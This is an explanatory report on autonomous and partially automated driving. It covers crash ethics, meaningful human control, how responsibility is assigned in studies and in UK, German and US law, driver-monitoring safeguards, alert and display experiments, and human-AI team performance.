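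Li and Okhrin show what a design rule could look like. Their simulated car counts only the risk to itself in "selfish" mode. In "ethical" mode, it considers the average risk to everyone, how unequally that risk is shared, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer.

These aims can conflict. Suppose one manoeuvre puts 6 units of risk on a cyclist and none on the driver, while another puts 4 units on each. The first has the lower average risk (3 against 4), but the second shares the risk equally. Leaving aside the worst possible harm, the car should choose the first only if average risk counts more than six times as much as inequality. Someone has to set that weight, which is a moral judgement. The calculation also depends on what the car detects. Li and Okhrin assume it perceives its surroundings correctly, but neither Ford did so in the BlueCruise crashes.

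When owners have time to think, their choices can be quite sensitive to risk. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), people programmed a car to hit either a wall, which endangered the driver, or five pedestrians. They chose the wall more often when the risk to the driver was low and the risk to the pedestrians was high. In a further experiment, 111 people set how high the risk to the pedestrians had to be before the car would switch to the wall. They set a higher threshold when the driver was in greater danger, but many would accept a greater risk to themselves than to each pedestrian.

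Personal settings still create a problem. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* describes research showing that people approve of cars that sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but prefer to buy cars that protect them. De Melo and colleagues illustrate the conflict with four owners who choose whether their cars would hit a wall or pedestrians. If all four choose the wall, each gets 16 points, and if all choose the pedestrians, each gets 8. But if only one chooses the wall, that owner gets 4 and the others get 12. So each owner may choose to protect themselves, although all would be better off if nobody did.

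For this reason, the philosophers Gogoll and Müller argue that an outside body should impose the utilitarian rule on everyone. De Melo and colleagues found that people are less selfish than this argument assumes, since many chose the wall, especially when other owners did too. But their participants faced no real risk. However selfish owners are, a common rule also gives pedestrians some say, because they can vote for the people who make public rules but can't choose the settings of the car that might hit them.

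### Should a person still have the last word?

The case for having a person decide in the moment is partly about dignity. Wang (2026), in *Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance*, objects that rules set in advance reduce passengers' lives to numbers and decide their fate before the accident happens. On this view, a person should make the final decision and software should only assist. About 91% of the students in Ju and Kim's study would give control to the driver in an emergency. A person at the scene may also notice something that no rule covers.

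The best reply is that a rule chosen in advance is also a human decision, and people can take time to think, hear objections and consider those outside the car before making it. A driver with two seconds can do none of this, and may be choosing between their own life and a stranger's. Wang concedes that passengers can do almost nothing in the milliseconds before such a crash, so giving them the final say would give them a choice they have no time to make.

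This reply is weaker when the car can slow down or stop and wait. Wang notes that Waymo's driverless cars ask remote staff for guidance at construction barriers, at accident scenes and when a traffic officer is giving hand signals. A person has time to think in these situations, so there is much less reason to decide every answer in advance.

The reply also does not justify removing the brake pedal. If a driver brakes because the car has not detected a child, the driver and the car's designers already agree that the car must not hit the child. The driver is correcting a mistake about what is on the road, which takes much less thought than deciding whose life matters more.

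## Does a human override keep anyone responsible?

A driver who can override the car is usually still legally responsible, but they have meaningful control only if they understand the system and have time to act. Otherwise, they may be blamed for a crash that someone else could more easily have prevented. When a car drives itself, a British law passed in 2024 makes a named company responsible for how it drives.

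### What makes control meaningful

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics worried that a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" without deciding anything. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) applies these conditions to cars.

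Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, rather than getting the right result by luck. A car that brakes for cyclists only because its software has learned to recognise bright jackets does not meet this condition, since it would fail to brake for a cyclist in a dark coat.

The reasons can be those of people other than the driver. A driver in a hurry may want to tailgate, but lawmakers and other road users have good reasons for the car to keep its distance. A car that prevents tailgating can therefore be under better human control than one that allows the driver to do it.

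Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. That person's decision may come long before a crash. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but is responsible because they earlier decided to drink and drive. Similarly, an engineer can be responsible for a crash years after deciding how much evidence the car needs before it brakes.

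A responsibility gap arises if nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition. Engineers may know the car's limits but assume that the driver will deal with them, while the driver accepts responsibility but overestimates what the car can do. This can easily happen when the owner's manual does not specifically mention a limit, as with BlueCruise and stopped vehicles.

An override is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A driver may have one but lack the knowledge or time to use it. A car with no steering wheel could still be under meaningful control if it responds to the right reasons and its makers understand it and answer for it. These two conditions do not settle whose reasons should count, so people can accept both and still disagree about whether a car should put its passengers first.

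### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who is formally in charge but has little control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's main examples come from outside driving. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and managers had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, a problem Airbus already knew about and had begun to fix on other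 planes.

The way regulators certify autopilots helps explain this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Takeover requests in cars could have the same effect. If the rules required ten seconds' warning and the car gave ten, a driver who needed twelve would seem to be at fault.

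Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which might have stopped the car. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

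Uber's safety driver was looking down before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. She was therefore at least partly to blame. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to catch its software's mistakes, in a job that makes it hard to stay alert. The driver and the company both contributed to the death, but only the driver received a criminal penalty.

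People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The machine displayed an error suggesting that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians could learn of an overdose only from patients who reported pain. The public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence is a handful of famous cases, so it does not show how often moral crumple zones form.

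### Shared steering or all-or-nothing handover

Carmakers might give drivers more meaningful control by changing how driver and car share the steering. George and colleagues tested this with 24 people aged 23 to 36 from Delft University of Technology. Wearing a virtual reality headset, they steered along a rural road and overtook slower vehicles while others approached in the opposite lane. They could not change their speed, which was fixed at 50 km/h. In every automated run, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and would have hit the rider if the driver had not steered away.

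The experiment compared two ways of dividing control:

- With shared steering, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel at the same time.
- With all-or-nothing handover, a firm enough push on the wheel gave the driver full control. The automation gradually resumed steering once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

Each person drove once without automation and four times in each automated mode. After each automated run, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible, safe and understood by the car, among other things. The simulator recorded how quickly they reacted, how hard they turned the wheel, how often they took over and how close they came to hitting the motorcyclist.

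With shared steering, participants reacted sooner, used less force and had a longer time to collision. But the researchers timed reactions differently in the two modes, so some of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement. The difference in time to collision was less statistically decisive (p = 0.03), but it is better evidence because they calculated it the same way for both modes.

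Participants felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference between the modes. The researchers predicted 15 links between what people did and how they felt, but confirmed only one. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation pushed against each other. Taking over more often did not make people feel significantly more responsible. People felt more in control when they reacted more slowly, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

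Participants may have felt responsible whatever they did because the researchers had told them to intervene whenever the car behaved unsafely. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed some real links. Still, its results are a good reason not to treat a feeling of control as evidence of control, since drivers may sincerely accept responsibility for a car they cannot manage.

### How much depends on the driver

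Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that does not rely on feelings. It estimates how much of the outcome depends on the person and not on the machine. If X is what the driver does and Y is what the car recommends, then:

responsibility = H(X given Y) / H(X)

Here H(X) is entropy, a measure of our uncertainty about what the driver will do, and H(X given Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the car's recommendation. The driver's responsibility is zero if they always follow the recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if their actions have no connection with it.

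Suppose a car recommends braking in half of a set of difficult situations and carrying on in the other half. The driver follows each kind of recommendation 90% of the time. Overall, the driver brakes in half of the situations, so H(X) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(X given Y) = −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = 0.47 bits

The driver's responsibility is therefore 47%. The table shows how it changes if the driver follows the car more or less often.

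| Driver follows the car | Driver's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 100% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

A sensible driver overrides a better machine less often, so the driver's share of responsibility shrinks as cars improve. Douer and Meyer calculated the operator's share for a weapon system that distinguishes targets from other objects. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as its operator, the operator's share fell below 20%. The share was larger when the operator and the machine's designers disagreed strongly about which mistakes were worse, because the operator then had more reason to reject the machine's advice. A driver whose moral priorities differ from the carmaker's might also keep a larger share, if there is enough time to override the car.

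In a laboratory test reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to judge from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. As an aid, a red or green light also classified each item. Half of the students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and the rest saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart. All the students used both an accurate light and a less accurate one.

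| Student's task | Light | Best share for the student, according to the model | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the accurate light took on almost four times as much responsibility as they should have. They would have made better decisions if they had ignored the rectangle and always followed the light. Giving a person more influence can therefore make the results worse.

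The measure describes causes, not blame. A driver who decides by tossing a coin scores 100%, while a careful driver who independently reaches the same decision as an excellent car every time scores zero. The measure also doesn't account for the stakes, so in the example a driver who overrides the car once in 100 decisions has only 8% of the responsibility, even if that override saves a life. Because it averages over many decisions, it is of little use for judging a particular crash, although *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds measures for single past events.

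The idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it, is most useful for revealing a mismatch between a person's duties and their influence. Drivers risk ending up in this position if the law makes them answer for everything the car does but they control only a small part of it.

### Whom people blame

Observers seem willing to shift some responsibility from a driver to an AI system, even one that only gives warnings. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to read about a driver whose AI warning assistant was on or off, and to rate how responsible the driver and the assistant were for the outcome, from −100 to 100. The table shows how the average ratings differed when the assistant was on.

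| Outcome | Driver | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 28 points lower | 47 points higher |
| Crash avoided | 43 points lower | 137 points higher |

After a crash with the assistant on, participants still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the two roughly equally. They therefore gave the assistant much more credit when a crash was avoided than blame when one happened. Their ratings did not depend on whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the steering wheel, and they held it responsible even though they described it as a tool.

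Another 194 people read the crash stories with a device that the researchers did not describe as AI. When the device was on, they did not hold it more responsible, but they rated the driver's responsibility 17 points lower. Longin and colleagues treat this drop as no effect because it was not significant in their main analysis. However, the range they give for it, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero, so even an ordinary warning may slightly reduce the blame on a driver.

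The participants rated the driver and the assistant but not the carmaker. An AI system cannot compensate a victim, so blaming it achieves little unless the company behind it is held responsible.

People who oversee a machine may also judge themselves by how much choice they seemed to have. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone in ten videos. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had seven seconds to choose from six actions. A simulated AI blocked the unsuitable ones, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever they did.

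Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, although none of them could have prevented the last crash. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Being able to refuse therefore did little to make those with one action feel they had a choice.

Limiting people to one option was also the only restriction that made their decisions more accurate, so the safest design was the one that weakened their sense of responsibility. Flying a drone in a simulation is very different from driving, but a supervising driver faces a similar problem. The brake pedal makes it look as if the driver has a choice, and they may feel guilty about a crash they had no realistic chance of preventing.

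### Who answers in law

Legal systems agree most about partial automation, where the driver remains responsible, and differ more once the car no longer needs constant supervision. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes furthest in moving responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat, although its main rules are not yet fully in force. The table compares who is responsible for the driving in three countries.

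| | United Kingdom | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | The driver | The driver; the car's keeper is also liable for damage | The driver, sometimes together with the carmaker |
| Conditional automation | Under the 2024 Act, an authorised company while the car drives itself | The person who switches it on is still the driver, but may look away; the keeper is also liable | Varies by state |
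| Driverless operation | Under the 2024 Act, an authorised company, with a licensed operator overseeing the car | The keeper is liable for damage, and a technical supervisor can stop the car | Varies by state, but usually a company |

The British Act calls a person under conditional automation a "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it while a self-driving feature is on. A user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of how the car drives. Someone who overrides the system by taking the wheel stops being a user-in-charge and generally becomes responsible for the driving again. That might make some people hesitate to step in.

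While the car drives itself, the "authorised self-driving entity" is the company responsible for it. A public register will name this company for every authorised vehicle, according to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the authorisation must also state how to switch each feature on and off and where it may operate. These rules fit the tracing condition well because they identify who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

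Victims also need compensation. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes that a 2018 British law already gave insurers the role of compensating people hurt in accidents involving automated vehicles. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

German law keeps more of the responsibility with the driver. Since 2017, drivers have been allowed to take their attention off the road under conditional automation, but they must take over without delay when the car prompts them or when it is obvious that they need to. The car has to record when control passes between the driver and the system, which helps courts establish which was driving. The keeper, the person or company that runs the car, is liable to victims even when not at fault.

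A 2021 German law allows driverless cars in approved areas if each has a technical supervisor. This is a person, usually remote, who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. That makes the job more realistic than supervising partial automation, because the car can stop and wait for an answer.

The United States has no single rule, because states decide most questions of liability and traffic law. In California, the person in the driver's seat counts as the operator of an autonomous vehicle even while it drives itself. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of a traffic violation if the seat is empty.

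In the United States, a carmaker can be held partly responsible for a crash even if the driver overrode its system. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had dropped his phone and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025, a federal jury blamed both the driver and the car's design. It found him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

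### Does the EU AI Act apply to cars?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI can understand its limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. These duties do not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves vehicles that need EU type approval to the EU's separate vehicle safety laws. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under those laws.

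For now, vehicle regulations set a car's oversight requirements. For example, the United Nations rules for conditional automation on motorways, which the EU uses, require the car to check that the driver is available and to let the driver override it. These rules cover the car's design, while liability after a crash depends on national law. EU countries must also apply a new product liability directive to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly covers software, which should make it easier for victims to hold a manufacturer responsible for a defect in the code that drives the car.

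## What helps drivers rely on a system the right amount?

Drivers in a simulator feel more aware when the car shows them what it has detected, and practice may help drivers take back control more safely. Other measures, such as showing the car's planned path or adapting alerts to the driver, have raised trust or satisfaction but have not clearly improved performance. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators or tests of the cars' features, so it is unclear how many crashes any of these measures would prevent.

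More trust is an improvement only if drivers trusted the car too little before. A useful measure helps them tell when the car is right and when it is wrong. If it works, drivers should react earlier to failures and have fewer collisions, without making more unnecessary takeovers.

### Showing what the car sees

A display can reveal a failure even when the system gives no alert. If the windscreen shows a coloured box round everything the car has detected, a pedestrian without a box is a sign that the car may not stop. But a missing box is harder to notice than a flashing light.

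Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested such displays with 48 drivers in a simulator with partial automation. They split the drivers into four groups of 12. One group had no display, one saw boxes round what the car had detected, one saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and one saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

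Each driver experienced six silent failures. In three, the hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, was in plain view. In the other three, it was hidden at first, for instance behind a parked car. Depending on the display, the hazard had no box, the green line ran straight through it, or both.

After each failure, drivers rated their awareness of the situation (average 5.2, highest 7) and their trust in the car (average 46, highest 91). The table compares each display with no display.

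| Display | Awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What the car has detected | 0.61 higher | No significant difference |
| Where the car plans to go | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

Showing the planned path raised trust in a car that failed just as often as the others. After a silent failure, extra trust is more likely to harm than help. Drivers were also less aware when they saw both the path and the boxes than when they saw the boxes alone, possibly because the windscreen was too crowded.

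None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, because in a further analysis all three raised awareness, and more aware drivers took over successfully more often. But the direct and indirect effects add up to 0.44 for the boxes, 0.19 for both displays together and −0.02 for the planned path, on the scale of the statistical model. The planned path may therefore have brought no net benefit, although these estimates are rough because each group had only 12 drivers.

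The awareness ratings may also be unreliable, because drivers gave them when they already knew whether they had taken over in time. Someone who had just failed to react to a pedestrian might well report low awareness. The simulator skipped ahead after every successful takeover, so the experiment did not test whether the driver's braking or steering would have avoided the hazard.

Darkness and hidden hazards affected whether drivers took over in time far more than the display did. In the researchers' model, the odds of a timely takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times lower for hidden hazards than for visible ones.

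The researchers also recorded drivers' brain activity through the scalp and muscle activity in the forearm and calf. Drivers who rated their awareness higher had less alpha activity, a brain rhythm that usually weakens when people pay attention to what they see. A car that could measure this rhythm might detect when its driver had lost track of the traffic. But the link was weak, since the model that included awareness ratings explained only about 5% of the variation in alpha activity.

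The muscle recordings show that a driver can be tense without being ready. Drivers' muscles were more likely to tense during a failure at night. Wang and colleagues describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers trust the car less and are more aware, but their table shows that awareness was 0.25 points lower at night.

A head-up display could also mark only the hazards the driver has overlooked. The car would compare what its sensors detect with where the driver has looked, and highlight, for example, a cyclist the driver has not yet looked at. This would keep the windscreen clearer than drawing boxes around everything. It might suit a person who is driving or has just received a takeover request, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which hazard markings on the windscreen improved takeovers. But it could not help with a silent failure in which the car had missed the hazard,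 and it might leave a cyclist unmarked because the driver had looked at them without noticing them.

### Alerts that change with the danger or the driver

Graded alerts, which get stronger as a danger becomes closer or more likely, helped drivers avoid hazards in Jones's experiment. Under conditional automation, a quiet alert could also mean that the car may be unable to handle the road ahead.

For *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance* (2022), a university report funded by the US Department of Transportation, Souders, Agrawal and Peeta tested 134 people in a driving simulator. The car chimed once when it might not be able to handle the road ahead, and three times when the driver had to take over. The researchers suggest that the early chime helped people who expected too much of the car to respond as well as the others. But everyone had the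 early chime, so the experiment cannot show what difference it made.

An adaptive alert changes with the driver's state, giving an attentive driver a gentle reminder and a distracted one a loud instruction. For the University of Waterloo thesis *Dynamic Alert Design Based on Driver's Cognitive State for Take-over Request*, Umpaipant (2024) had 41 people supervise a simulated car on a motorway at 110 to 120 km/h. They met four hazards, including a moose in fog and a lorry cutting in.

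The mild alert was a half-second sound with a message to stay vigilant. The strong alert was three cycles of rising tones with a message to take control. People in the adaptive group got the mild alert when they were only supervising and the strong one when they were typing on a phone. The others got the same alert every time. The table shows how long people took to respond, excluding those who took over before the alert.

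| Alert | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Adaptive: mild, while only supervising | 4.15 seconds |
| Adaptive: strong, while typing | 2.83 seconds |
| Always mild | 3.28 seconds |
| Always strong | 3.05 seconds |

According to the thesis's abstract, people responded 1.75 seconds faster with adaptive alerts than with fixed ones. In the results, however, that figure is how much faster the adaptive group responded when typing than when only supervising. Overall, the adaptive and fixed groups did not differ significantly. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the adaptive group's slow responses to the mild alert, which did not tell people to take over. People also typed only in the last two drives, when they had had more practice.

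Five of the six collisions happened in the adaptive group, four of them after a mild alert. That is too few to conclude that adaptive alerts are dangerous, but it is a reason not to assume that a mild alert is enough for an attentive driver. Drivers in the adaptive group also rated the strong alert higher than the mild one, with average satisfaction of 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.2, and average confidence of 3.9 compared with 3.0.

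An adaptive alert also depends on detecting the driver's state correctly. In Umpaipant, this was unnecessary because the experiment determined who was typing. A real car would have to detect distraction itself, and if it misclassified a distracted driver as attentive, it would give the weaker alert to the person who most needed the stronger one.

### Cameras and reminders

Driver monitoring software uses a camera facing the driver to estimate where their head and eyes are pointing, and from this judges whether they are looking at the road. If the driver ignores the first reminder to pay attention, the car gives more urgent ones and may eventually slow down.

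The camera measures only where a driver is looking, so it would have missed the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments who watched the road but relied on the car to handle the hazard. It can also register a glance at a phone as a glance at the road, as BlueCruise probably did in Philadelphia.

In tests for IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down or take their hands off the wheel. In hands-free systems, the driver also held a phone-sized foam block. In these conditions, the car should prevent the automation from starting, or give an alert if the automation is already on. The alerts also have to escalate on time, as the table shows.

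| Time since the driver stopped paying attention | What the car must have started | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Two kinds of alert at once, such as a sound and a message | 313 metres |
| 20 seconds | A third kind of alert, or an emergency slowdown | 626 metres |
| 35 seconds | An emergency slowdown, whatever alerts it has given | 1,095 metres |

If the driver still does not respond, the car should call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists further requirements for a good rating. For example, the automation must not work above 80 mph or with automatic emergency braking (AEB) switched off.

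IIHS tested 14 systems from model years 2021 to 2024 and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None met every requirement for driver monitoring, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver monitoring camera. Lexus Teammate, the best overall, gave a sound and a visual alert after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. IIHS expected quick improvements, because at least one system did well in each category and software updates could fix some faults.

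These ratings measure whether a car has safeguards and do not show that drivers crash less with them. IIHS rated Ford's BlueCruise, the system in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, acceptable for monitoring and good for reminders, but poor overall and poor for ensuring that drivers use their seat belts and other safety features. A good score for reminders means that the car responds in time when a driver looks away continuously, but the driver in San Antonio kept glancing back at the road.

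Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.4 seconds. A reminder that requires five unbroken seconds of looking away will never come on, although the driver is looking away 80% of the time. A reminder that adds up the glances and is triggered when they total 10 seconds would come on about 12 seconds after the driver first looked away.

The NTSB (2026) wants the monitoring changes it recommended to Ford to apply to every new US car with partial automation. In April, it asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or a phone, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away.

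The NTSB also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing systems that keep drivers engaged and on setting a maximum speed suited to each system's abilities. It repeated an earlier request for cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. That technology might have helped more in Philadelphia than a better reminder.

The NTSB can only recommend these changes. According to the journalist David Shepardson, Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration", and NHTSA said it would review them alongside three investigations into BlueCruise.

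Adding up glances could also trigger a reminder for a careful driver who checks the mirrors several times before changing lanes. Unless the software recognises these glances as part of driving, drivers may come to see the reminders as false alarms and pay less attention to them.

### Letting drivers steer without switching off

Cooperative steering lets the driver adjust the car's position while the automation stays on. For example, the driver might move slightly left in the lane to give a lorry more room, and the car then resumes centring itself. If any touch of the wheel switches the automation off, drivers may learn to leave the wheel alone to avoid switching it back on. IIHS considers this a risk because physical involvement can help drivers pay attention to the road.

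Eleven of the 14 systems that IIHS rated allow cooperative steering, which means lane centring stays on when the driver steers. GM's Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems switched it off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers whose systems allow some manual steering are more inclined to take an active role. But these drivers own different cars from the others and may differ in other ways. They also may not react sooner to a hazard, even if they are more inclined to take part.

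Drivers in George and colleagues' study had longer times to collision with shared steering, which is some evidence of better performance. Just holding the wheel may not be enough, since it did not appear to help in Victor and colleagues' experiment. Shared steering might help more because the driver has to watch the road to decide when to adjust the steering.

### Instruction and names

Drivers begin to form expectations of a system before their first journey, from its name, its advertising and what the dealer says. Accurate instruction should prevent trust from starting too high. Souders and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Körber and colleagues introduced 40 people to conditional automation through a video, a written description and a practice drive, designed either to raise their trust or to lower it.

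The people given the favourable introduction spent less time watching the road and more on another task. They made riskier manoeuvres when they took over, and were more likely to crash when they needed to take over. This suggests that promotional material can make people drive worse.

But the two groups had also practised differently. The drivers given the cautious introduction had already taken over from the car in a dangerous situation similar to the later test, while the others had practised on an empty road. The cautious group may therefore have done better because it knew what to do, not only because it trusted the car less.

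Souders and colleagues removed this difference by giving everyone the same practice. All 134 participants watched a video that explained the driver's role and the car's limits. For half, the video ended with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over, while for the rest it ended with benefits that more advanced automation might bring in future. Neither the participants nor the experimenter who dealt with them knew which version they had seen.

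Each participant then completed three drives while typing numbers into a tablet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they watched the road or how well they took over. The only clear difference was that those who had heard about future benefits felt increasingly familiar with such cars. A brief reminder at the end of a video therefore seems to do little, at least for people who have just been told the car's limits. Both groups received that explanation, so the experiment does not show whether the rest of the video helped.

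Practice looked more useful. With each drive, the shortest time to collision during a takeover rose by an average of 0.76 seconds, and drivers braked and steered less sharply. They did not respond significantly faster, so the benefit seems to have come from what they did after taking control. Some of the improvement may also have come from the order of the events, which was the same for everyone and ended with a less dangerous one.

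Practice also had a drawback, as the share of time people spent looking at the road fell by about 22% with each drive. They may have learned to check the road more efficiently or become complacent. Souders and colleagues therefore suggest teaching drivers to keep scanning the road, as pilots are trained to keep updating their picture of a situation. Otherwise, training for takeovers that always come with a chime could leave people less prepared for when the system fails without warning.

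Written instructions have not worked well. A driver can know that a car has limits without recognising when it has reached one. In a 2019 simulator experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues, cited by Souders and colleagues, printed information similar to an owner's manual did not make people better at recognising when to take over. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, half an hour of training was little more effective than a short manual.

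Training may work better if it gives drivers a routine to follow. The RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) describes a University of Nottingham simulator study of two groups of experienced drivers using conditional automation. The group given behavioural training, which included a checklist, behaved in a more measured way and understood the car's limits better.

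A system's name reaches more people than training does. IIHS notes that carmakers sometimes use names implying that a car with partial automation drives itself. A 2016 online study by Nees, cited by Souders and colleagues, suggests that the way a car is described matters. People who read about a flawless self-driving car found such cars more acceptable than people who read about one that sometimes needed the driver's help. The study measured attitudes, so it remains uncertain how much a name changes the way people drive. Still, choosing an accurate name takes little effort and leaves fewer misunderstandings for training to correct.

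### When the car can talk

Carmakers could also put a conversational assistant in the car to explain hazards and prepare the driver for a takeover. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that this could create a new kind of misplaced trust. If the same assistant recommends a good restaurant, explains a traffic jam and describes what the car is about to do, its good advice may lead a driver to trust the car's driving as well, even though the assistant's skill at conversation is no evidence that the car can detect a stopped vehicle at night.

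Feng presents this as a possibility to investigate, and nobody has yet measured the effect. It is plausible because drivers often have little direct evidence of how well the car would handle a rare hazard, but they hear the assistant every day. If the assistant gave a convincing explanation after the car made a mistake, the driver might also start relying on the car again before anyone had fixed the fault.

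Conversation also makes it harder to judge whether a driver is ready. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may understand the scene or may only be doing as asked, and a camera would record the same glance either way. Asking which lane is open would be a better test, but it would take time and attention the driver might need to take over.

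Feng suggests testing whether good conversation inflates trust by varying the quality of the car's advice separately from the quality of its driving. Researchers could then see whether people with a helpful assistant watch the road less when the driving is no better. What the assistant says about the driver's role matters too. Telling drivers "You can continue reading" permits them to stop watching the road, so an assistant should say it only if the car can manage without them for long enough to regain their attention.

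## When does a driver with AI outperform either one alone?

People working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, is better alone. The combination tends to outperform both when the person is better at the task than the AI and can tell when the AI is wrong. On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers. Nobody appears to have compared them with attentive drivers who use good driver assistance on the same roads.

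### When pairs win and when they lose

A fair comparison needs separate scores for the person, the machine and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that reported all three. Participants included doctors, students and online workers, and most tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options.

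The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive g means the pair did better.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
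| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But where the AI was already better than the person, it usually did better alone than with the person. The method slightly favours working alone, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher of their two scores is partly due to luck. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss as large as −0.54.

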